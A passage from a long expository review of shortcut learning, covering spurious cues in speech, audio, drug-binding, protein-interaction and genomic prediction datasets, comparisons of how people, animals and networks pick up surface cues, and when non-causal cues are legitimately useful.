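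In *All I Hear is Noise?* (September 2026), Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five other collections. They used software to find the parts of recordings without speech, then compared classifiers trained on those parts with classifiers trained on full recordings. UCLASS includes only people who stutter, so its classifiers predicted the recording location instead. The table gives average F1 scores, weighted by class size, for classifiers that used wav2vec 2.0 features.

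| Collection | Speakers | Predicted | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 15 | Dysarthria (impaired muscle control in speech) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC | 275 | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | 112 | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | 37 | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | 128 | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The TORGO result rests on very few people. Jouaiti and Ma held out about a fifth of the speakers for testing, which is about three people in TORGO and seven in MDVR-KCL. With three test speakers, misjudging one could change the score by around a third, however many recordings each person made. Silence also beat full recordings in TORGO with two other sets of features, but those comparisons used the same few speakers. It is reasonable to conclude that silence carries some information in TORGO, but not that it carries more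 than speech.

The tie in the depression data is also less alarming than it looks, because neither classifier had learned much. Both scored 0.74, and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, since 209 of the 275 people were not depressed. UCLASS shows that rooms leave traces in the sound that identify the dataset, but these would help a diagnostic model only if patients and healthy people tended to record in different places.

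NeuroVoz may be the most interesting case, because it has more speakers than TORGO and its makers report using the same equipment and conditions for everyone. With one of the other feature sets, silence scored 0.71 and full recordings 0.72. Either the conditions differed in a way nobody noted, or the "silences" contained traces of the illness, such as breathing or faint speech that the software missed. Jouaiti and Ma say that they have not identified the cues, and that speech may still contain useful signs of these disorders.

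### Finding audio cues automatically

In all these cases, somebody had to suspect tempo or silence before testing for it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, propose a method that describes a classifier's cues in words. It needs the classifier's outputs but no access to its internal workings:

1. A program divides each clip into pieces a tenth of a second long and blanks out different combinations of them. By comparing the classifier's outputs, it estimates how much each piece matters.
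2. It keeps the most important tenth of the clip and silences the rest.
3. Six AI models that can process sound describe what remains.
4. A language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips from each class and proposes five sounds that recur in that class but not in others. The method keeps a sound if it appears in the results from at least three of the six models.
5. A person reads the list and decides whether any of the sounds is a shortcut.

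The researchers tested this on classifiers for applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound, they trained one classifier on clips in which it always occurred with a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on clips without the second sound. They then checked which classifiers had learned to rely on the second sound. The liquid classifier's recall, averaged over liquid and all other clips, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the women's voices that had accompanied the liquid were absent. The classifiers for applause, birds and cars also did significantly worse without the second sound, but the dog classifier, trained on clips with ticking clocks, did not.

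The method clearly identified three of the four learned cues: laughter for applause, male speech for cars and speaking for liquids. Its output for the fourth, the wind that accompanied birds, was only "Continuous Sound". The results did not include clocks for the dog classifier, or any of the planted cues for the classifiers trained without them.

These results are promising, but a developer who did not already know the shortcut would have more labels to interpret. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the list also included "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". Bolaños and colleagues trace the beep to music that the editing had cut short and the explosion to a misdescription of applause. Crowd noise was common in the applause clips, so it might be another shortcut or part of what applause sounds like. The method would probably also have trouble with the cues in the music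 and speech studies. It identifies sounds at particular moments, whereas tempo depends on the spacing between sounds. It also silences most of each clip, so it is poorly suited to finding a classifier that relies on silence.

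## Shortcuts in molecular, protein and genomic prediction

Most drugs work by attaching, or *binding*, to a protein in the body. Laboratory tests of binding are slow and expensive, so researchers train models to predict it. Binding depends on both partners, because the molecule has to fit a pocket in the protein and its electrical charges have to suit those around it. Suppose there are two proteins, and molecule A binds only the first while molecule B binds only the second. Each molecule and each protein binds in half of its pairings, so a model that considers only one partner can do no better than guess. The same applies to predicting whether two proteins interact. In real datasets, however, a model can often predict the answer from one partner alone.

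### Drug molecules without their proteins

DUD-E is a widely used collection of 102 proteins, 22,886 molecules known to bind them, and over a million *decoys*, which are molecules presumed not to bind. Its makers chose decoys with physical properties similar to those of the binders. To avoid including molecules that did bind, they kept only the quarter of candidates whose structures least resembled a binder's, which also made the decoys easier to recognise.

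Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained neural networks on three-dimensional models of molecules in protein pockets, then trained others with a single dummy atom in place of the protein. The average AUC was 0.98 either way. This is limited evidence that the networks ignored the protein, because each network's examples all contained the same one. In a stricter experiment, they trained networks on ten proteins and tested them on the other 92. The AUC was 0.80 with or without the protein.

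The networks could have used two cues. Molecules that bind the same protein tend to resemble each other, and decoys differ from binders because of how the makers chose them. To separate these cues, the researchers replaced the decoys with molecules that bind *other* proteins in the collection. These are the average AUCs for networks that received only the molecule:

| Protein in the test | Original decoys | Binders of other proteins as decoys |
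|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Different, with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Different, with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

A network that has learned which molecules bind one protein should do no better than chance on an unrelated protein. It still beat chance with the original decoys, but not with the replacements, so it had learned to recognise decoys. The resemblance between binders explains why the values in the first row stay high, and it can help a chemist who wants variations on a known drug. Recognising decoys is useless outside DUD-E, because nobody selects the molecules in a real chemical library the way those decoys were selected. Torralba and Efros called this kind of problem negative-set bias.

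### Counting known partners

A model can also use both partners and still ignore their chemistry. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, describe a *topological shortcut*, in which a model predicts binding from each partner's record in the training data. They summarise that record as a *degree ratio*,

*ρ* = *k*⁺ / (*k*⁺ + *k*⁻),

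where *k*⁺ is the number of partners that a molecule or protein is known to bind and *k*⁻ is the number it is known not to bind. One molecule in their data, Ripk1-IN-7, had one positive result and two negative ones, so its ratio was 1/3.

In the example below, a plus sign means the pair binds, a minus sign means it does not, and the two question marks are pairs held back for testing.

| | Protein P | Protein Q | Protein R | Protein S | Degree ratio |
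|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule A | ? | + | + | − | 2/3 |
| Molecule B | + | + | − | − | 1/2 |
| Molecule C | + | − | − | − | 1/4 |
| Molecule D | + | − | − | ? | 1/3 |
| Degree ratio | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | |

A simple rule is to average the two ratios. The average is 0.83 for A and P, so the rule predicts that they bind, and 0.17 for D and S, so it predicts that they do not. The rule uses no information about molecular structure. It will often be right about new pairs of familiar molecules and proteins, but it cannot make a prediction when both are new, because neither has a ratio.

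Real records are even more lopsided. Of the 10,416 molecules in the training data for DeepPurpose, a deep-learning program, 92% had only positive or only negative results. A statistical model that used only the numbers of positive and negative results had an AUC of 0.86, the same as DeepPurpose. Chatterjee and colleagues also shuffled the chemical structures and protein sequences while keeping each molecule's and protein's record of results. DeepPurpose still had an AUC of 0.84, so it apparently used the structures mainly to tell molecules and proteins apart. When both the molecule and the protein were new, its AUC fell to 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the statistical model. DeepPurpose may therefore have learned a little chemistry, although its scores varied considerably between parts of the data.

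Their own program, AI-Bind, changes both the data and the inputs. It adds negative examples so that every molecule and protein has both positive and negative results, choosing pairs that are far apart in the network of known binding. It also describes molecules and proteins using representations learned from much larger collections that contain no binding results. Its AUC on new pairs was 0.75. DeepPurpose scored 0.65 on the same data, which is a fairer comparison than the earlier 0.61. Most of the added negatives are guesses, since nobody had measured whether those pairs bind.

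The topological shortcut still affects recent work. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, found that a baseline using only the proteins' degree ratios, with no information about the drugs, performed about as well as advanced models. When they built test sets in which each drug and each protein had about as many positive results as negative ones, the baselines fell close to chance, and MIDTI, a deep-learning model, also did much worse. They found the same pattern in predicting which viruses infect which bacteria and which pairs of drugs work well together against a type of cell.

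### Interactions between proteins

Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, gave an early warning about testing protein interaction predictors on proteins that also appear in the training data. They divided test pairs into those with both proteins in the training data, those with one, and those with neither. The performance of seven prediction methods differed significantly across the three classes. In a random split, over 99% of test pairs had both proteins in the training data, because each protein appears in many pairs.

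About 44% of human proteins appeared in reliable records of interactions, so both proteins are familiar in about 19% (0.44 × 0.44) of all possible pairs. Only one is familiar in 49%, and neither is in 32%. A score from a random split is therefore little evidence of how well a model would do on the four-fifths of pairs a biologist might ask about in which at least one protein is unfamiliar.

Many later papers still used random splits and reported accuracies of 95% to 99% for deep networks given only the proteins' amino acid sequences. Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) retested six such methods in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*. They scrambled the interactions in the training data so that each protein kept roughly its original number of partners but the partners were wrong. A model could not learn from these pairs which proteins interact.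 Accuracy on real test pairs still reached 97% in the best case, and most scores fell only slightly.

The methods' scores could also be predicted from the proteins' training records. In one dataset, 87% of the interacting test pairs and 86% of the non-interacting pairs contained a protein whose training record clearly indicated the right answer. A method that got all of those pairs right and guessed the rest would score 86.5% + 13.5%/2 = 93.25%, close to what most methods achieved. The same calculation gives 95.5% for a second dataset. For a third, whose makers had tried to prevent this problem, it gives 72.75%, again about what most methods scored.

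Lopsided records allow shortcuts, and random splits also cause leakage, since a test protein may be nearly identical to one in training. Bernett and colleagues addressed both problems by dividing the proteins into two groups with as little similarity between them as possible, then training on pairs within one group and testing on pairs within the other. Every method then performed at or near chance. On a new dataset built this way, the best accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

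Better inputs have since raised that figure modestly. Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*, used the same dataset but described each protein with ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Two of the earlier designs improved from about 53% to 63%. The best of seven models reached 64.5%, and more elaborate designs made little difference. They suggest that reliable predictions may need other information, such as the proteins' three-dimensional structures.

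### Familiar complexes in the test set

The problem remains even when models are given the structure. PDBbind is a database of about 19,000 *complexes*, each a protein with a molecule bound to it, and their measured binding strengths. Researchers usually train on PDBbind and test on a benchmark called CASF. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) found that 49% of the CASF complexes had a close match in the training data, meaning a complex with a similar protein, a similar molecule in a similar position, and a similar binding strength.

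CleanSplit is the training data with these matches removed, along with many near-duplicates within it. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that a prediction is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Method | Error, original training data | Error, CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
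| GEMS, the researchers' own network | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy's typical error rose from a factor of about 11 to about 30. Some of that increase may come from the filter itself, which kept training complexes that resembled a test complex but differed from it more than tenfold in binding strength. These would mislead a model that relied on resemblance. GEMS provides separate evidence of leakage. When trained on the original data, its error was 1.223 on the whole benchmark but 1.483 on the half with no close matches in that data. Training on CleanSplit reduced the error on that half to 1.367, even though CleanSplit is smaller.

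Graber and colleagues also conclude that GEMS understands how proteins and molecules interact, because its predictions were much worse when the protein was left out. This result shows that GEMS used the protein, but not that it understands the interaction. A model could also use the protein by learning that some proteins tend to bind strongly, whatever the molecule. Testing GEMS on the same molecules paired with the wrong proteins would be more informative.

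### Altering the binding site

*Co-folding* models, of which AlphaFold 3 is the best known, predict a protein's shape and the position of a bound molecule together. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether four such models respond to the chemistry of the binding site. The first test used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. All four models placed ATP in or very near its correct position.

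The researchers then replaced the 11 amino acids in contact with ATP in three ways:

- Glycine, the smallest amino acid, removed the side chains that had held ATP in place. All four models left it there.
- Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, filled the pocket. Two models kept ATP entirely inside, and the other two moved it but still favoured the pocket.
- Amino acids with opposite properties changed the pocket's shape and chemistry. The models still put ATP in the pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

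The researchers ran physical simulations to check that binding should have stopped. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the normal protein, 42% with glycine, and never with the other two changes. The glycine test is therefore poor evidence of a mistake, but the other two tests are good evidence.

They repeated the changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. After each kind of change, it kept the molecule in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. They did not simulate all of these complexes, so some of the altered proteins might still bind the molecule. The models also always output a position for the molecule, even when it should not bind.

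The likely explanation is that most of the input hardly changed. These models search databases for related sequences and structures, and a protein with 11 altered amino acids will probably bring up the same relatives as before. Recognising a protein's family is a good way to locate the pocket in a natural protein, but not in a redesigned one. Memory of a particular complex cannot fully explain the result, because three of the models also kept a drug-like molecule in place in a MEK1 complex that none of them had trained on.

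The models did respond to some changes in the molecule. When the researchers progressively blocked the parts of glucose that bond with its protein, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first change. They count this as expected, but in their simulation the altered glucose still stayed bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 probably moved it too soon. A follow-up, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026), reports that models that predict a protein's own shape can also be insensitive to disruptive mutations.

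### Recognising the chemist

A model can also use clues about who made a molecule as a shortcut. Chemists often reuse the same building blocks and work on the same target proteins, so a molecule's structure may show whose laboratory it came from. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested this on ChEMBL, a public database of published results. They trained a classifier to predict a molecule's author from its structure, choosing among 1,815 authors. On test molecules with different core structures from those in training, the classifier ranked the right author first for 27% and in the top five for 60%, compared with 0.15% for a baseline that used only how common each author was.

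They then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule would be active against a protein. This model received the protein's name and the classifier's probabilities for the 1,815 authors, but not the molecule's structure. Its AUC was 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a model that received the structure and the protein's name. They conclude that models can predict activity largely by inferring what a chemist was trying to achieve.

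The evidence for this is weaker than the two scores suggest. Both models predicted poorly, so neither had learned much chemistry to begin with. The author probabilities were also calculated from the structure and preserved much of it. Simple classifiers given only those probabilities could tell whether a molecule had particular structural features, with a median AUC of about 0.9, so the second model may have used chemical information indirectly. The experiment shows that molecules carry a strong signature of the chemists who made them, much as X-rays do of their hospitals, but not how far ordinary activity models depend on it. A better test would be to train on some chemists' molecules and test on other chemists' molecules, as Blevins and Quigley recommend.

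### Genes and tissue samples

Genetic data can be lopsided in the same way as drug and protein data. Suppose a program has to predict which small changes in DNA cause disease, and its data contain 100 known changes in each of ten genes. In each of five genes, 90 of the changes are harmful, and in each of the other five, only 10 are. A program that gives every change the most common label for its gene will score 90% on a random split, but 50% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless changes from each gene. It also could not help a doctor who needs to know whether an unfamiliar change in a known disease gene is harmful.

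Confounders cause similar problems in predictions about tissue and cells. *Paired evaluation of machine-learning models characterizes effects of confounders and outliers* (2023) examines how breast cancer subtype confounds predictions of whether a drug will work on the cancer's cells, and how age confounds predictions of Alzheimer's severity from brain samples. It proposes evaluating a model on pairs of samples, where changing which samples are paired can expose a confounder.

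Suppose a drug works on 16 of 20 cell samples of one cancer subtype and on 4 of 20 of another. A model that detects only the subtype has an AUC of 0.80. Pairing each of the 20 samples that respond with each of the 20 that do not gives 400 pairs. The model ranks 256 of them correctly and 16 wrongly, and gives equal scores in the other 128, which count as half. If only samples of the same subtype are compared, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50, so the model would add nothing for a doctor who already knew the subtype.

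### What stricter tests cost

The easiest safeguard is to test a baseline that cannot follow the intended rule, such as a model given only part of the input. *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* (2022), a review, passes on the advice to train one model on the molecules alone and another on the proteins alone. A baseline that only counts known partners, or uses only the identity of whoever produced the data, serves the same purpose.

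Stricter splits leave less data for training and testing. Suppose a dataset contains every pairing of 100 molecules with 100 proteins, and a researcher holds back 20 of each for testing. The training set then has 80 × 80 = 6,400 pairs and the test set has 20 × 20 = 400. The researcher must discard the other 3,200 pairs because each combines a partner from the training set with a held-out one. With three kinds of partner, such as two drugs and a type of cell, the same procedure discards 48% of the data and leaves only 0.8% for testing. Ahmadian and colleagues add that some methods rely on the network of known partners and cannot make predictions about new ones.

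Their alternative keeps familiar partners but balances each one's positive and negative results. They also train a model on a different balanced selection in each pass through the data, because a single selection had too little variety. This uses more of the data, but a balanced test does not measure how well a model would do on new proteins or with the proportions of binders found in practice.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as similar. Graber and colleagues found a test protein and a training protein that shared only 53% of their sequence but had identical binding pockets, so they compared shapes as well as sequences. *Leak Proof PDBBind*, by Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), limits the similarity of both proteins and molecules between training and test sets. Such splits are now in regular use. *GRIPHIN* (2026) reports results on the usual PDBbind test set, CleanSplit and the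 leak-proof split. But no split removes a cue that is present throughout a dataset. DUD-E uses the same method to choose decoys for every protein, so networks trained on 11 other proteins had AUCs above 0.9 on the enzyme COMT, although none of the 11 had a closely related sequence.

A random split is still suitable for some purposes. *DEEPScreen* (2020) notes that it gives a good indication of how well a model will find new binders that resemble known ones, which may be all a chemist needs when adjusting an existing drug. Park and Marcotte also accept random splits for researchers who care only about pairs of proteins that both appear in the training data, provided that they state this limitation. For a newly discovered protein with no known partners, the relevant score is for pairs in which neither protein appears in the training data.

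## Surface cues in human and animal learning

Other animals, students and laboratory volunteers sometimes get right answers from the wrong cue, as Clever Hans did, so shortcut learning is not unique to machines. But when researchers train people and networks on the same pictures, the two often rely on different cues.

### Rats and blocked cues

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that navigated a maze, apparently by using slight differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the colours apart once the experimenters controlled for odour. Nicholas Rawlins told the story to one of the article's authors in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. It is better attested than the tank legend, but it is still an anecdote, with no published data on how many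 rats there were or how well they did.

*Blocking*, an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin described in the 1960s, concerns the order in which an animal meets its cues. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food may fail to learn that a tone, added later, predicts it equally well. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of animal learning, explains why. Each cue has a strength that starts at 0, and the animal's expectation of food is the sum of the strengths of the cues present. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

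*α* × (outcome − expectation),

where the outcome is 1 if food arrives and *α* sets the speed of learning. With the light alone, its strength climbs to 1. When the tone joins it, the expectation is already 1, so the difference is zero and the tone's strength stays at 0. If the light and tone had appeared together from the start, each would have risen to ½.

Gradient descent changes the weights of a simple linear network in the same way, so such a network would also show blocking. Blocking can mislead a learner, but it can also help. An animal that has already learned a core feature may ignore a spurious cue that appears later.

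### Students and physics problems

In 1976 the education researchers Ference Marton and Roger Säljö distinguished *surface* from *deep* approaches to learning, roughly the difference between memorising a text and trying to understand it. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two invented students. Alice has immersed herself in Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob has learned the chapter by rote. Bob does better when asked whether Hannibal had 19, 34 or 40 elephants. Research on exam formats, including a 1998 study by Scouller, suggests that surface learning helps on multiple-choice exams but usually fails on essays. Setting essays also encourages students to learn differently.

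Bob is an imperfect example of shortcut learning. He has memorized the chapter and the exam tests him on parts of it, so he resembles the lookup table more than the program that relied on grass. He can also find out what kind of exam is coming and study accordingly, which a network cannot do.

Physics students offer a closer parallel. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked novices and experts to sort physics problems into groups. Novices tended to group them by surface features, such as whether a problem involved a ramp or a spring, and experts by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. If every ramp problem in a textbook calls for the same equation, a student who chooses equations by looking at the diagram will do well on further exercises from that book, then fail on a ramp problem that needs a different principle. The experiment is only indirect evidence that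 novices would make this mistake, because sorting problems does not show how people solve them.

### One pixel among 50,176

People and networks can be compared directly only if they learn from the same cues. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) tested networks first. They enlarged the small photographs of CIFAR10 to 224 by 224 pixels and changed one pixel in each. The pixel's colour and approximate location depended on the picture's class, such as horse or aeroplane. Networks trained on these pictures almost always classified new ones correctly when the pixel still matched the class. When the researchers gave each class another class's pixel, accuracy fell to chance or below. Without the pixel, one of the two networks was close to chance.

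One network came to rely on the pixel even though it had first learned to classify the unaltered photographs with about 90% accuracy. After further training on pictures with the pixel, it scored 0% when the pixels were swapped and close to chance when they were missing. This is the reverse of blocking, because the new cue displaced earlier learning. In another test, 10% of the training pictures lacked the pixel, but accuracy without it was still only about 70%.

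The researchers largely prevented this by replacing the network's first layer with fixed edge detectors modelled on cells in the visual cortex, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 95% to about 70%. The study did not test people. They would presumably have missed a nearly invisible pixel, but that would reflect the limits of their eyesight more than how they learn.

### People who ignore the better cue

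In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) used cues that people could see. Learners had to sort abstract figures, made of coloured patches arranged in five bars, into five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The figure's overall shape indicated its category, and so did a second cue, which varied between experiments. After training, the researchers showed figures with only one of the cues, or with the shape of one category and the second cue of another.

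Each experiment had 25 participants. They learned only the shape when the second cue was a single patch, the colour of one segment, or the average size of the patches, and they scored 20% to 24% when tested on the second cue alone. The researchers then weakened the shape cue by including it in only 80% of the training pictures, while the second cue appeared in all of them. People still scored 18% to 24% on the second cue, but the network, which had already favoured that cue, now relied on it almost exclusively.

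People did not always prefer shape. When the second cue was the colour of the whole figure, 13 of the 25 relied on colour and 12 on shape. When the shape cue was weaker, 18 relied on colour. Hardly anyone used both cues, although a statistical model that made the best use of the training pictures did.

A further experiment removed the shape cue altogether and gave each group of ten people only one cue to learn:

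| Only cue available | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Location and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four. People stayed at chance on the last two, even when the researchers told them what to look for, showed them examples, offered more money and displayed each picture for three seconds instead of one. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people failed because of the demands on memory. To learn the segment rule, a person has to remember five colours from each figure and compare them with those of earlier figures in the same category. Eyesight was not the problem, because in a pilot study people could point to where a patch had been to within about a quarter of its width.

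Prior experience is another possible explanation, since adults have spent their lives recognising objects by shape. Malhotra and colleagues tested this with a network already trained to rely on shape using altered photographs. They then froze 49 of its 50 layers. The network still relied on the second cue when that was the better predictor. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, although training on altered photographs is a poor substitute for years of seeing real objects. The amount of practice also differed. People had 300 training trials in the main experiments, while the network trained repeatedly on 2,000 pictures until it stopped improving. The researchers accept that some people might have switched cues with much more training.

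Ignoring the patch would protect someone if the patch later stopped predicting the category. But in the experiment without a shape cue, ignoring it was a failure to learn.

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, measured how much accuracy people lose when they miss a useful cue. They showed 99 people clouds of moving coloured dots and asked them to press one of two keys. The motion determined the right key. The colour was random at first, then began to indicate the right key too, without any announcement. After 400 more trials, 57.6% of people reported using the colour, while the rest had not noticed it or not used it. On trials where the motion was hardest to see, those who reported using the colour scored 91.4% and the others 68.7%. The colour was a legitimate cue because nobody had told them which feature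 to use.

Simple networks behaved much the same way. Only some began using the colour, and they did so late and abruptly. Their training included a penalty that suppressed inputs that had not been useful, so a network could miss the colour cue just as a person could. In a similar task, *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children* found that 7 of 22 children and 7 of 21 young adults came to use a hidden colour cue, though a difference between the ages could easily go undetected in such small groups.

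### When people and networks make the same mistakes

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, gave 207 people and 207 small networks exactly the same training. Both had to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad by their wings, antennae and body pattern, each of which had two forms. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight possible bugs. The other two bugs were exceptions, and a learner needed all three features to get every bug right. A learner who used only that one feature would score 75% overall and 0% on the exceptions.

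People and networks both began by using the simple rule. In the group that saw a constant mix of bugs, people scored 44% on exceptions in the first block of trials, below the 50% expected from guessing. The corresponding networks also fell below chance, to an average low of 34%. Scores below chance indicate that learners were applying the rule to the exceptions, not just failing to learn them.

The order of training mattered to both. The table shows the share that followed the rule and its exceptions in the final test.

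| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Some of this resemblance arises because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, noise and rate of random answers to match people's average accuracy. But they used the same settings for all three training orders, and making exceptions gradually more common improved the networks' performance on them in 34 of the 35 settings tried. *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* similarly reports that a bad training order can make training and test scores diverge in both people and networks.

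A second experiment by Rubruck and colleagues tested the effect of prior experience. Before the main task, 1,027 people learned to sort different bugs, either by one feature or by a combination of two. For those who had started with one feature, making exceptions gradually more common raised the share who learned the full solution from 41.7% to 78.8%. For those who had started with a combination, the share rose from 51.4% to 73.4%. People in the first group had learned that most features did not matter, and apparently needed more help to notice them again. Networks showed the same pattern unless the researchers prevented their internal representations from changing.

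The wings are part of the intended rule, so relying on them alone is more like relying on the word "not" than relying on grass. The experiment is good evidence that people and networks can both learn a rule that is too simple. It does not show that they would choose the same cue in a photograph, which has far more than three features and where people already have strong habits.

### Morgan's Canon and its critics

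Around the turn of the twentieth century, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues adapted this principle, known as *Morgan's Canon*, to advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. They argue that people find it hard to imagine solving a difficult task differently from how humans do, and so assume that a network that recognises objects must use their shapes.

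Such a rule is useful because observers can read too much into simple behaviour. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) gives the example of Braitenberg vehicles, which follow very simple rules but look as if they feel fear or love. In AI safety, *Position* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers who report behaviour such as deception define it in observable terms and list two to five other explanations, such as role-play or confusion. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), Jeffrey Bowers, a co-author of both planted-cue studies, and his colleagues think there is remarkably weak evidence that networks recognise objects as people do, and call for tests that could prove the claim wrong.

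The objection to the Canon is that it guards against crediting an animal or machine with an ability it lacks, but not against overlooking one it has. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics of deep learning often overlook abilities because they compare networks with an inflated idea of human ability, a bias Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*. One reply to the charge of reward hacking is that people are notorious for it too. The bug experiment fits this argument. More than half of the people who saw a constant mix did not end up following the full solution, so failing on the exceptions does not by itself make a network unlike a person.

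Buckner acknowledges that the argument doesn't show that networks think as people do. The argument is also compatible with the Canon, provided that researchers apply the Canon to people too. Bob's exam result is no better evidence of historical understanding than a network's i.i.d. score would be. The Canon becomes unfair if any imaginable shortcut counts as an adequate explanation. A proposed shortcut should also predict where the model will fail, as McCoy and colleagues' three rules did for BERT.

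Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does. A system can fail at a task despite having the relevant knowledge, because performance may also depend on limits such as memory or motor control. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests they know something about it. Other failures reflect a real difference in competence. Because chimpanzees cannot make the sounds of English, researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language, but he still did not learn its grammar. For fairer comparisons, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each.

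By this standard, the people in *Feature blindness* may have failed because of limited memory, which is one of Firestone's own examples of a limit on performance. A fairer test would let them compare the pictures side by side, or restrict the network to 300 examples and a small memory. The original result would still stand, but the new test would help show whether people cannot learn the rule at all or just cannot learn it from pictures that disappear after a second.

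The test format may also have exaggerated a well-known difference between people and networks. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin to argue that networks rely on texture and people on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture in these pictures also filled the background, which made networks more likely to use it. They add that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

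Researchers removed one kind of information at a time from pictures, then tested neural networks and 20 people, who picked a name for each picture from a written list. When the researchers smoothed the texture, an older type of network kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into a grid of 36 squares and shuffled the squares, that network kept 28%, compared with 76% for people and 65% for a newer network. These results suggest that the older network depended heavily on local shape. They are less conclusive about texture because, by the researchers' own measures, the smoothing left about half of it in place.

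Fairer tests have not removed every difference between people and networks. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) examined which individual pictures are difficult for each. Klein and colleagues concluded that the known disagreement arises early in vision rather than in later processes in people, such as memory.

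## When a non-causal cue is the right one to use

Removing a reliable cue makes a model's predictions worse, though developers usually try to remove any unintended cue they find a model using. A forecast only requires a dependable association between two things, such as moonlight and tides in Bell and Wang's example. Tides are largest around the full moon and the new moon, so someone who knew only the brightness of each night could expect large tides on the brightest and darkest nights. The link is not causal, but it is as dependable as the moon's orbit and would mislead a forecaster only if something else interfered, such as a new street lamp beside the light meter.

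### Predicting a cause from its effects

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two directions of prediction. In causal prediction, the input causes the label, as when a program predicts from a gene's sequence how a cell will splice it. In *anticausal prediction*, the label causes the input. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 leads to the image of a 7, so a program that reads handwriting infers a cause from its effect. Doctors do the same when they infer a disease from its symptoms. A doctor who could use only the causes of a disease would have to ignore the symptoms, which are often the best evidence.

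Anticausal predictions can go wrong when the disease becomes more or less common, but a developer can often correct them. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the process by which a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. In the earlier chest drain example, a drain multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by nine however common the condition is, so a developer who knows the new rate of disease can correct the predictions without newly labelled X-rays. This would not help in an emergency department where nobody has inserted a drain yet, because the process that leads from a collapsed lung to a drain has changed.

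Some effects of an outcome are more stable predictors of it than others. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom's link with cancer differs between populations with different skin tones. If the other symptom's link is the same across populations, a model that uses that symptom and the causes will be as stable as one that uses only the causes, and could be more accurate.

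### Causal features compared with all features

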